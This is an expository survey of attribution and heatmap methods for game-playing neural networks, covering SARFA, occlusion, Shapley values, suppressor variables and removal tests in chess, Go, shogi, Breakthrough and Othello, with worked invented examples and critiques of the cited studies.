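The best evidence that players benefit from heatmaps comes from chess. *Explain Your Move* starts from a position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The tactic depends on a white knight on a4, which protects the bishop. White's queen on d1 plays no part, but two older methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, highlight it because removing a queen changes the value of any position. They also highlight a black pawn on c6, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

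SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, aims to leave out both. It removes one piece from position *s* to get *s′*, and compares the engine's ratings of the moves that are legal in both. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected result of move *a*, and $\hat a$ the move to explain. The first term, specificity, measures how far the removal reduces the appeal of $\hat a$ relative to all the moves:

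$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

The second term, relevance, checks whether the removal has reshuffled the other moves. Let $R(s,a)$ be the same kind of share, calculated without $\hat a$. Then

$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} R(s',a)\,\ln\frac{R(s',a)}{R(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}.$$

*K* is 1 if the other moves keep their relative standing, and it approaches 0 as they change more. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

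$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

An invented position with three legal moves shows the effect. The move to explain has a *Q* of 2, and the others have 1 and 0.

| Piece removed | What happens to the three ratings | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | all fall by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 2 falls to 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 0 rises to 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The queen disappears from the map, as intended. The pawn only fades, although removing it left the rating of the explained move unchanged. If removing the pawn had instead raised the second-best move's rating from 1 to 3, *K* would be 0.85 and the score 0.55, so the relevance term can be weak when the second-best move was already rated highly.

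The paper's Go example uses MiniGo, an open program modelled on AlphaGo. Four white stones threaten three black ones in a corner, and Black plays a stone that begins to surround the attackers. Greydanus and colleagues' method highlights almost every stone on the board. SARFA highlights the four white stones and the surrounding black stones that could help capture them.

To measure agreement with experts, the paper used 100 chess puzzles with a single correct move and asked three players rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. A piece counted as marked if most of the players chose it. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a random piece that the experts had left unmarked kept the figure at 0.92.

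In a second test, forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve fifteen puzzles, each with one of three heatmaps or with none.

| Shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

With SARFA, players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than with no map, and were about 14% faster. The paper claims gains of "nearly 25%" in accuracy and 31% in time over existing approaches, but the results in its table don't match those figures for either rival method. It also describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, although players who saw them solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map. The table has no margins of error.

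Still, SARFA's narrower focus makes sense. Someone who asks why an engine chose a move wants to know what favours it over the alternatives, and highlighting a queen that supports every move equally would distract from that. The players' results suggest that this focus helps people find what matters in a position.

### Useful to players, faithful to the network

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, whether or not people find it plausible. The puzzle study doesn't measure faithfulness. Stockfish had found the solution, and the map highlighted the pieces involved, so players received a hint. Anyone who knew the solution could colour in the same pieces by hand, and that would probably help players just as much.

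Greydanus and colleagues score a piece by the squared change in value after perturbing it. A bright queen is therefore correct as an explanation of the value, because removing the queen does change the value. Players in the study nevertheless did worse with these maps than with no map. A map can accurately show what affects a value output and still distract someone looking for a tactic.

Agreement with experts has a similar weakness. The three experts marked what matters for the correct move, not what Stockfish had calculated. If an engine found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would show that reason and agree less with the experts. The paper also compared the harmonic mean with other ways of combining its two terms and preferred it because it matched the experts best, which favours plausible maps whether or not they reflect the engine's calculation. SARFA's claim to faithfulness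 rests instead on changing the board and running the engine again, so that each Δp is an actual change in the engine's preferences.

A value network can supply the ratings for SARFA, with $Q(s,a) = -V(s_a)$ if it always evaluates positions for the player to move. But in Othello, removing a disc can make the move being explained illegal, a problem that chess largely avoids. If f5 would flip only e5, for example, removing either e5 or the anchor disc on d5 makes f5 illegal. The published formula compares only moves that are legal on both boards, so it gives neither disc a score. Counting an illegal move as having zero probability would give both discs a large Δp, but that would come from the rules of Othello, not from anything the network had learned.

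In *Improving Interpretability of Shogi AI's Moves Based on Feature Attribution*, Hirose, Waga and Suenaga (2023) met a related difficulty in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their earlier version of SARFA flipped single inputs of a network, which produced impossible boards, such as one with a pawn that didn't attack the square in front of it. (It also kept the sign of Δp, which the original formula cannot handle when a piece counts against the move.) The new version instead rearranged pieces into legal positions and scored each feature by comparing rearrangements that changed it with those that did not.

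To compare the two versions, the researchers started from a blank input, added features in order of their scores, and tracked how soon the network favoured the chosen move. Over 500 positions from professional games, the new version averaged 0.256 and the old one 0.663, where 1 is best. They suggest that part of the gap is because a pawn and its attack always change together on legal boards, so both receive credit even if only one matters. The test probably favours the old version somewhat, since partly filled inputs are also impossible boards. But their explanation for the gap also applies to Othello, where a placed disc and the discs it flips change together on every legal move.

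*Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go* (Pang and Ito, 2021) uses occlusion to find which parts of the board matter for the predicted next move, and combines Grad-CAM maps with the board to explain that prediction. It also offers these visualisations as a way to understand what happens during training. A policy network predicts moves, so even a faithful map of one would not explain a value output. If a viewer finds the bright region sensible, that shows only that it fits their own reading of the position.

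Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. Mandai and Kaneko (2018), who tried two gradient methods on Go networks, mention teaching beginners as one use for such heatmaps. A beginner may learn from a plausible heatmap even if the network reached its output in another way.

### An input can matter without predicting anything

Observation can also miss an input that the network does use. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second contains only the interference. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the second channel has as much weight as the first even though it contains none of the signal. Such an input is called a suppressor variable.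 The number of empty squares might be one in Othello.

The same arithmetic applies to an invented Othello evaluator. Let *z* be +1 if the mover goes on to win and −1 otherwise. Let $x_2$ be +1 if the last move flipped many discs and −1 if it flipped few, and suppose the number flipped is unrelated to the result. Let $x_1 = z + x_2$ be the mover's lead in discs, on a suitable scale. The evaluator computes $x_1 - x_2$.

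| Result *z* | Disc lead $x_1$ | Flips $x_2$ | Output $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the flips alone predict the winner no better than a coin toss. The disc lead alone predicts the winner three times in four, and the two together always do. Changing $x_2$ from −1 to +1 while keeping $x_1$ fixed lowers the evaluator's output by 2. But the flips have no correlation with the result or with the output, so someone studying game records would wrongly conclude that the evaluator ignores them.

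In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the other, a suppressor, has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative channel.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, showed that permutation importance assigns importance to a suppressor, just as the gradient does. Permutation importance shuffles an input's values between examples and records the loss of accuracy. Pixel flipping, a popular test of faithfulness that removes inputs and measures how much the model's output degrades, also assigns importance to a suppressor. The "pattern" of Haufe and colleagues, which scores each input by its covariance with the output, gives a suppressor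 zero. In the Othello table, the pattern is 1 for the disc lead and 0 for the flips.

Whether zero is the right score depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes an input's influence on a model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only inputs with such a relation should be called important. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the choice depend on the user. An applicant who wants to know why a model refused them credit needs an explanation that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease needs one that is true to the data. The claim about flipped squares concerns the model, so the right score is the gradient's nonzero one rather than the pattern's zero.

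*Explainable AI needs formalization* goes further, claiming that in an equivalent example, intervening on the suppressor would not even affect the model's output. This is true if the intervention is on the process that generates the data, because $x_1$ then changes along with $x_2$ and the two changes cancel, but it is false if someone edits the model's input while holding $x_1$ fixed. An Othello player who chooses a different move makes the first kind of change, and a researcher who flips one disc in the network's input makes the second. Researchers who run experiments on flipped discs have to state which kind they are making.

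### Networks that agree on everything anyone has observed

If two networks rely on different features but give the same answers on every available position, studying their outputs on those positions cannot tell them apart. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built such networks for images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit was below 5, it selected the second digit; otherwise it selected the third. The correct answer was 1 if the selected digit was at least 5. In the images available to an observer, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could solve the task by reading either shape or colour.

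The researchers tested 18 networks. Some were trained on images whose colours always matched the digits, some on images whose colours matched less often, and some had a known mixture of colour and shape built in. All scored at least 98.6% on new images of the observed kind, and those that read colour scored highest, at 100%. Recolouring digits, or swapping a large digit for a small one, revealed the difference between the colour readers and the other networks. For the colour readers, an explanation based on shape mispredicted the output probability by more than 0.05 on 32% of the edits.

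More data of the same kind did not help. Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones, but disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of edits to a single digit. When the training data included exceptions to the correlation, with one digit in ten given a random colour, the disagreement fell to 3% as the training set grew.

Othello games contain many such exceptions. A black disc on e5 can appear whether or not Black has played f5, since Black may have flipped e5 with another move. Training on varied games should therefore constrain how a network uses that disc more than perfectly matched colours constrained the digit networks. But the games never include a board where Black has just played f5 and left e5 unflipped, so they don't determine what a network will return for that board.

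Retraining the same network may also change which features it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It assumes that chance variation in training can lead a model to rely first on any feature in a correlated group. If so, two equally strong Othello networks could have different heatmaps for the same move, both of them faithful.

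Khanzadeh and colleagues also offer a way to choose edits efficiently. Their procedure keeps a list of candidate explanations, makes an edit on which they disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong output. With small edits to the digits, it needed an average of 13.6 edits per image before the remaining candidates agreed on every edit within the allowed range. The procedure works only if the list includes a correct explanation. In three networks, the pointer's information bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied. The candidates all agreed about that unit, so the procedure had no basis for choosing edits to test it. When the allowed edits included changes to the unit, 97% of runs over the widest range ended with a false guarantee. Twenty further edits chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

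## Removing pieces and measuring the effect

Each score in an occlusion map comes from an experiment that edits part of the board and leaves the rest the same. The network always returns the same number for the same input, so the edit must have caused any change in the value output. If the map is bright at e5, the content of e5 therefore affects the value output and is not merely correlated with it.

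But each score gives the effect of only one replacement on one board. Occlusion usually empties the square, whereas a claim about flipped discs concerns a change in their colour, and the two edits can have very different effects, as they did for d4 in the b2 example. Many heatmaps also come from gradients or other formulas that don't involve removing anything. To test whether the bright squares in those maps also have large effects, researchers have removed the highest-ranked pieces and measured what happens.

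### Seven heatmaps in Breakthrough

Pálsson and Björnsson (2022), in *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, tested seven heatmap methods on the board game Breakthrough. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, reports the same experiments in more detail. The study used a small board of five columns and six rows, on which each side starts with two full rows of identical pieces. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and can capture only on a diagonal. The first player to reach the far row or capture every opposing piece wins, so there are no draws. Captured pieces leave the board, unlike discs in Othello, so a Breakthrough position with one piece removed is usually still valid.

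Like AlphaZero, the network outputs a value between −1 and +1 and a set of move probabilities. It learned from 630,000 games against itself. Its input shows only the current position, so that explanations would not depend on earlier positions. The researchers had no objective measure of its strength, but they report that it consistently beat its human opponents, including an expert-level chess player.

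Four of the seven methods are occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which the study estimated from random orderings of the inputs. A fifth, LIME, turns inputs on or off in many copies of the board, fits a linear formula to the resulting evaluations, and uses the formula's weights as scores. GradientShap is a version of integrated gradients that adds noise to the input and can take its baselines from a set of examples. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, then passes the differences back to the inputs by fixed rules.

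For the main experiment, the researchers collected 10,000 positions by stopping self-play games after 10 to 30 moves. The network then played each position out against itself, once as it stood and once after the player to move lost the piece that a heatmap ranked highest. The researchers repeated this with the lowest-ranked piece. They sorted the positions into nine groups by the network's value output before the removal. The table shows the win rate of the player to move in the middle group, where the value averaged 0.00, and in the most favourable group, where it averaged 0.90. With nothing removed, the win rate was 0.51 in the middle group and 0.90 in the most favourable group.

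| Method that ranked the pieces | Even positions, highest removed | Even positions, lowest removed | Favourable positions, highest removed | Favourable positions, lowest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GradientShap | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
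| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With most methods, removing the top-ranked piece from a favourable position turned a nearly certain win into an even game. Removing the lowest-ranked piece made no difference, so being a piece down does not by itself explain the drop. Gradient times input picked out less important pieces than the other methods did.

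The methods differ more clearly in evenly balanced positions. With gradient times input, it hardly mattered whether the player lost the highest-ranked piece or the lowest. With integrated gradients, the gap between the two cases was only 0.05, because losing the lowest-ranked piece also hurt the player. With LIME and the Shapley value, the gap was about 0.2.

Removing the piece with the lowest Shapley value raised the share of wins from 0.51 to 0.58. Pálsson suggests that the removal may help the player avoid zugzwang, where every available move makes the position worse. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because a player with fewer pieces usually has fewer spare moves. The piece may instead have been blocking other pieces.

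The study gives no margins of error or group sizes. If the nine groups were equally large, each would contain about 1,100 positions, and a win rate near one half would have a standard error of about 0.015. The results for occlusion, LIME, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT in favourable positions are therefore too close to rank. Gradient times input did worse than these methods by much more than the standard error.

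A more serious gap is the lack of a randomly chosen piece for comparison. Removing the lowest-ranked pieces shows how small the effect of a removal can be, but not the average effect. Without that average, we can't tell whether gradient times input, which brought wins down to 0.66, did any better than picking a piece at random.

The researchers also trained a second model, made of decision trees, to predict each piece's heatmap score from eight simple features, including the piece's row, whether it was among the player's most advanced pieces, how many captures it could make and whether another piece supported it. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The row contributed most for all three of the heatmap methods they show. Its contribution was twice that of the next feature for occlusion (0.75 against 0.37), five times for the Shapley value (1.44 against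 0.29) and more than six times for integrated gradients (3.59 against 0.56).

High scores for advanced pieces make sense in Breakthrough, because those pieces are closest to winning. But a person could highlight the most advanced piece without running the network. If removing that piece reduced wins by as much, the drop from 0.90 to 0.50 would show that advanced pieces matter in Breakthrough but would be very little evidence about the heatmaps. In Othello, the corresponding comparison is between flipped discs and unflipped discs of the same colour in similar places.

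### Removing pieces one after another

The researchers also took positions in which the player to move was a slight favourite, removed that player's pieces in order from lowest-ranked to highest, and recorded the share of wins at each stage. If the ranking is good, the player should keep winning until few pieces remain. LIME and the Shapley value did best, while occlusion and gradient times input did clearly worse than the other methods.

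Occlusion was therefore the best or joint best method for choosing one piece to remove from an even or favourable position, but one of the worst for choosing a series of pieces. An occlusion score measures the effect of removing one piece from the full board, so it may no longer apply once five other pieces have gone. LIME and the Shapley value use boards with many pieces missing, much like those in the series test. Each experiment favours the methods whose calculations resemble it, so neither can establish which heatmap is best in general.

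Another test removed no pieces. In each self-play game, one piece eventually reached the far row, and the researchers checked the score each heatmap method gave that piece four moves earlier. They expected a good heatmap to rate it highly. LIME and the Shapley value did so, the gradient methods did less well, and occlusion did worst.

Occlusion's low scores are not necessarily wrong, however. If a player has two pieces that can each reach the far row in time, losing one of them does not cost the game, and a value network that recognises this should barely change its output. The score would then be a correct answer to the question of what happens without that piece. The researchers' expectation that the winning piece must be important is reasonable, but it is still a person's judgement of the game. (In later work they retrained networks without examples of whole concepts, which gives a firmer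 standard.)

### What wins the game and what changes the value output

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining a reinforcement learning program's behaviour (which move it chooses), its outcomes (what result it gets) and its predictions (what result it estimates). A claim that flipped discs drive a value output is about a prediction, but the Breakthrough experiments measured outcomes.

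Measuring win rates instead of the change in value output was a strength of the design for occlusion. Occlusion scores are already changes in the value output, so measuring that output again would have been circular. The win rates show that the network's value depends on pieces the program needs to win. For the other six methods, the change in value output would have been informative, and measuring it takes much less computation than playing out a game because it needs only one more run of the network. But the results table gives the average value output only before the pieces were removed.

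Win rates can substitute for the value output only if the two rise and fall together. On the original boards they did, although the network was overconfident. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an average value of 0.45 corresponds to winning about 72% of games, but the player won 64%. An average value of −0.45 corresponds to winning about 28%, but the player won 36%. The agreement could be worse on boards with a piece missing. For example, the network might overlook a defender and give the same value after it is removed, even though the player would lose a few moves later.

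Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give examples of such mismatches in both directions. In one, a coordinate affects the prediction but not the outcome. An agent moves around a small grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 10 on reaching the goal. Going north is always best. The agent gets 8 points from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row, so the best prediction without knowing its position is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and receive 8 points whether or not it knew the coordinate.

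In the other example, from noughts and crosses, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block. With best play by both sides every game is a draw, so a perfect value function returns 0 for every position the agent meets, and each of the nine squares has a Shapley value of zero. Yet the opponent's two marks matter a great deal for the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose.

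These zeros depend on how one treats a hidden square. Beechey and colleagues average over positions that occur in the agent's games, all of which are draws. If one instead erased an opponent's mark and evaluated the new board, the agent might have a winning position, and the value would change. The Breakthrough experiment made this sort of edit, removing the piece for both players. When Beechey and colleagues explain an agent's performance, the piece stays on the board, but the agent no longer knows it is there. An Othello player could lose a game by overlooking a disc, even if removing that disc from the board would not have hurt them.

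### Tests on the value output itself

Mandai and Kaneko (2018), in *Visualization of Neural Network Inference in the Game of Go*, measured the value output directly and included a random comparison. They trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's but smaller for Go on a 9 × 9 board, using one position from each of two million games that the Go program Aya had played against itself. When the network chose moves by looking one move ahead with its value output, it won 62.9% of games against Pachi, another Go program.

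The researchers made their heatmaps from the plain gradient. The input covers the current board and the seven before it, so each point on the board has several entries, and they scored each point by adding up the absolute gradients of its entries. They also tried SmoothGrad, averaging the gradients over 128 copies of the input with random noise added. For 9,947 positions from 100 games, they deleted the stone on the brightest point from all eight boards and recorded the absolute change in the value output. For comparison, they deleted a random stone or the one with the lowest score.

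From the middle of the game onwards, deleting the stone on the brightest point changed the value more than deleting a random one. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient, and its advantage grew with the amount of noise, although noise made little difference for the network's move probabilities. Because this test measures the value output and compares the highlighted stones with others, it gives better evidence than the Breakthrough win rates do that a heatmap can identify the pieces that output depends on.

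The results were reversed in the opening, where deleting random or lowest-ranked stones changed the value a lot and deleting the stone at the brightest point hardly changed it. Mandai and Kaneko think that deleting a random stone early in the game produces a rare position, absent from the training games, for which the network's value is erratic. This is plausible, and it would mean that a large change in value does not always show that a stone is important.

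The opening results may also partly reflect how often the brightest point had no stone to remove. When that point was empty, the researchers removed nothing, so the change was exactly zero. After ten moves, at least 71 of the 81 points are empty, and a plain gradient can be large on an empty point. Anyone repeating the test in Othello should count empty and occupied squares separately.

Mandai and Kaneko also made a heatmap for the value that the program reaches after searching ahead. This value is the average of the network's outputs over all positions in the search tree *T*:

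$$\hat v(s_0) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} v(s).$$

If no move in the tree captures a stone, each move only adds a stone and passes the turn. The gradient for the original position is then an average of the gradients for the later positions, with the sign reversed where needed for the input that marks whose turn it is. The researchers used this shortcut even when captures occurred. To test it on 1,000 positions, they added random noise to the brightest point instead of deleting its stone, because a deletion would have changed which positions the search visited. Noise on that point changed the value more than noise on a random point, especially when the noise was strong. The shortcut would be much less suitable for Othello, where every move changes discs already on the board.

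Removing a piece also cannot show how an empty square contributes. The shogi study by Hirose and colleagues rearranged pieces as well as removing them. In one position, a forced mate in three moves depends partly on a square being empty, since a piece there would have blocked a check. That square received the third-highest score in the position, but a heatmap based only on removals would have left it blank. The same problem arises with an open corner in Othello, where testing the corner's effect requires putting a disc on it.

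Ota and Nakazawa (2024), in *Visualization Methods for the Decision-Making Basis of Shogi AI Moves*, highlight attacks (which squares a piece bears on) instead of pieces. In dlshogi, a strong shogi program, they found that the highest-ranked attack strongly influenced both the value and the move probabilities. Highlighting relations between squares may suit Othello too, because a disc often matters for the line it completes, and a conventional heatmap can only colour the individual squares on that line.

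### Discs that replace each other and discs that need each other

Removing one piece at a time can miss an effect when another piece has the same effect. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority. When all three vote for a bill, it would still pass without any one of them, so a removal test gives every party a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each party ⅓, because it also includes each party's effect when other parties are absent.

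Pieces that are effective only together cause the opposite problem. Pálsson shows a Breakthrough position in which White's pieces on d4 and c3 can win the game together without help from other pieces. If White's advantage depends on having both, occlusion attributes the full advantage to each piece, as it did for the two squares in the product $x_1 x_2$.

Both problems can affect flipped discs. In an invented Othello position, the mover holds f5. The opponent holds c5, d5, e5, d4 and e4. The opponent also holds c6 and b7, on the diagonal from d5 to the corner a8, and f6 and g7, on the diagonal from e5 to the corner h8. All other squares are empty. The mover plays b5 and flips c5, d5 and e5. The mover could not play in either corner before, but now the disc on d5 can anchor a move to a8 and the disc on e5 can anchor a move to h8.

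Suppose evaluator A returns 0.60 if at least one corner is available to the mover and 0 otherwise. Evaluator B returns 0.60 only if two corners are available, on the theory that the opponent moves next and can usually block one threat but not both. The table shows what happens when we turn one or both of the important discs back to the opponent's colour and change nothing else.

| | Evaluator A (one corner is enough) | Evaluator B (needs two corners) |
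|---|---|---|
| Output after b5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Output with d5 turned back | 0.60 | 0 |
| Output with e5 turned back | 0.60 | 0 |
| Output with both turned back | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion score of each disc, with its old colour as baseline | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value of each disc | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For evaluator A, occlusion gives the discs on d5 and e5 scores of zero, because the mover keeps one corner when either disc is flipped back. The disc on c5 and the placed disc on b5 also score zero, since neither evaluator uses them directly. The heatmap is therefore blank, and a user might conclude that the flips had no effect, although they produced the entire value. For evaluator B, the scores of d5 and e5 add up to 1.20, twice the actual value.

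The Shapley value divides the 0.60 correctly in both cases, but it gives the two evaluators identical maps. The four outputs at the top of the table show whether one disc is enough without the other.

LIME and the Shapley value may have done better than occlusion in the sequential Breakthrough test because some pieces do the same job as another piece. Occlusion can rank both pieces in such a pair near the bottom, and the player then loses both early. LIME and the Shapley value also use evaluations of boards where one of the two is already missing, so they are more likely to show that the other matters. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not check how often its positions contained such pairs.

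A test of a claim about flipped discs should therefore turn them back together as well as one at a time. If turning back the whole group leaves the value unchanged, the flips may still have effects that cancel out, which only turning back smaller groups would reveal. A move that flips *k* discs gives $2^k$ combinations, or 8 for the three discs here and 262,144 for a corner move that flips 18. A small network can evaluate all of them. But only one of the 8 boards after b5 is a legal result of that move.

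## Impossible boards and changes that respect the game

Testing the three discs that flip after b5 requires evaluating seven boards that the move could not have produced. A value network learns from positions that occur in games, and its training does not control its output on boards unlike those positions, called off-distribution boards. If turning e5 back lowers the value by 0.3, the network may depend on that disc, or its output may be erratic because the board is unfamiliar. Mandai and Kaneko suspected erratic output when random deletions early in the game disturbed their Go network.

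Even if an edit to e5 produces an impossible board, a change in the output shows that the output depends on e5 for some inputs. But the size of that change, say a drop of 0.3, may be a poor guide to how much e5 matters in positions from real games.

### An argument from chess, and a trained mask

Hammersborg and Strümke (2024), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, argue that removal tests are unsuitable for chess. Methods that score an input by trying similar inputs assume that a small edit leads to a similar case, which is often false in chess. The paper shows two positions that differ only in where one black pawn stands. A group of pieces that is mostly inert in one position threatens mate in one move in the other.

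This differs slightly from the worry about training. A strong network should rate those two positions very differently, because the pawn decides whether the attack works. So the example doesn't prove that a removal test would give a wrong answer. It is a better argument against assuming, from the effect of one edit, that the pawn contributes the same amount wherever the other pieces are.

Their alternative restricts the playing network's input during training. A second network, the masker, receives the position and assigns a probability to each entry in twelve grids, one for each type of piece in each colour. The program keeps each entry with that probability, otherwise sets it to zero, and passes the result to the playing network. Both networks train together, with a penalty on the sum of the probabilities, so the masker learns to keep as few entries as the playing network needs. The probabilities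 then serve as the heatmap. Learning chess from recorded games takes about 12 million games, so the researchers trained the playing network to copy the move probabilities of an existing network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero.

Hammersborg and Strümke say this guarantees that the network never uses an entry the masker has removed. The guarantee holds only for the copy, which learned to play with gaps in its input. The original network had no masker and may well use squares that the copy doesn't. Also, the copy predicts moves, so its map doesn't explain a value output.

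The masks are hard to interpret too. In an earlier version of the paper, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) describe a mate-in-one puzzle in which the king about to be mated received low importance. They suspected that the copy could predict the king's location, because a king and a rook often stand together in that corner. When they moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose. The map therefore seems to depend on how hard a piece is to predict as well as on how much it matters. Hammersborg and Strümke concede that the penalty may make the networks disguise information instead of removing it. The masker receives the whole board as input, so the squares it shows could encode a hidden piece. In Othello, a masker might leave a flipped disc unhighlighted because the discs at either end of the line make its colour easy to predict, even if the value depends heavily on it.

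### How two chess studies dealt with illegal positions

Two other studies removed chess pieces anyway, and had to decide what to do when the result broke the rules. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, defines a piece's contribution as its Shapley value, calculated from boards that hold different subsets of the pieces. The evaluations come from Stockfish. A formula converts its score *s*, in hundredths of a pawn, into White's chance of winning:

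$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

A lead of two pawns becomes about 0.68. Both kings stay on every board, and the baseline is a board with only the kings, which is a draw and counts as 0.5.

Some subsets are illegal, for example because a player is in check when it is the other player's turn. Spinnato then gives the turn to the other side and, if the position is still illegal, assigns it 0.5. Switching the turn affects the scores because the positions being compared then differ in whose turn it is as well as in the piece. The default value can also give a piece unfounded credit. If one subset is illegal and gets 0.5, and adding a rook gives a legal position worth 0.95, the rook earns 0.45 in that comparison, whatever White's chances would have been without it.

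Spinnato acknowledges several limits. The method cannot score a king, since an engine cannot evaluate a board without one. In one example the best move is a king move to g1, and the heatmap cannot highlight the king. Many of the boards could not arise from the original game. Above about 14 pieces, not counting the kings, there are too many subsets for the method to be practical (14 pieces already have 16,384). Because a piece's score is an average over many boards, it is not the change in evaluation from removing that piece from the actual position.

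Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, use exactly that change. For a piece *x* in position *P*, with *E* for Stockfish's evaluation, they define

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \text{ without } x).$$

Tang and colleagues say they adopt Spinnato's definition, but theirs is occlusion with an empty square as the baseline. The two definitions can disagree as much as occlusion and the Shapley value did for the flipped discs after b5. They computed about 12 million occlusion values from one year of grandmaster games and trained a network to predict them, with an average error of about 0.65 pawns.

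Tang and colleagues leave out kings, and about 1% of the other values are missing, either because removing the piece was illegal or because Stockfish behaved unpredictably when running on several processor cores. In one example, a black rook on g6 shields the black king on h7 from a white piece on e4. Removing the rook would leave Black in check on White's turn, which is illegal. The definition therefore gives the rook no value, even though a piece that shields a king can be very important. They say that their definition ignores interactions between pieces, but they did not investigate whether the missing values bias their results.

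The values for strong pieces also came out low. The typical rook was worth 3.77 pawns and the typical queen 5.14, while traditional systems give about 5 and 9 or 10. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because Stockfish's scale follows the chances of winning. A player who has already lost a knight's worth of material is probably losing, so further losses change the evaluation less and less. The output of a value network trained on wins and losses should level off in the same way, so removing a disc from a nearly decided position can understate the disc's importance, as the gradient can.

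Both studies have an advantage over tests of a value network alone, which can use only the patterns it learned. Stockfish also searches ahead from the edited board according to the rules, so it can find a mate or a capture even if the position is unlike anything in its training data.

### Two ways to fill a missing square

Instead of leaving a missing square empty, one can fill it with contents from recorded games and average the outputs. Independent filling draws these contents without regard to the rest of the board, while conditional filling draws them only from games that match the squares that aren't missing. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent filling, while Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, recommend conditional filling.

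Janzing and colleagues use an example in which two inputs always match and the function reads only one of them. Suppose the inputs are the discs on h8 and g7, each coded 1 if it is the mover's and 0 if it is the opponent's. The network returns the code for h8 and never reads g7. Both discs are the mover's on half of the boards and the opponent's on the other half. On the board to be explained, both are the mover's.

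| Squares taken from the actual board | Average output, independent filling | Average output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| neither | ½ | ½ |
| h8 only | 1 | 1 |
| g7 only | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of h8 | ½ | ¼ |
| Shapley value of g7 | 0 | ¼ |

Independent filling gives h8 all the credit, because revealing g7 never changes the average. With conditional filling, the two squares share the credit, because revealing either one determines the other. But independent filling requires evaluating boards where g7 belongs to the mover and h8 to the opponent, which appear in no recorded game.

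Frye and colleagues point out that a network that read g7 and ignored h8 would give the same outputs on every recorded position. Conditional filling gives both networks the same scores, while independent filling gives them opposite scores. They consider this a weakness of independent filling, because someone could train a network to hide a bias from it. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The independent score for sex fell to zero in the second version, but the conditional scores were similar in both.

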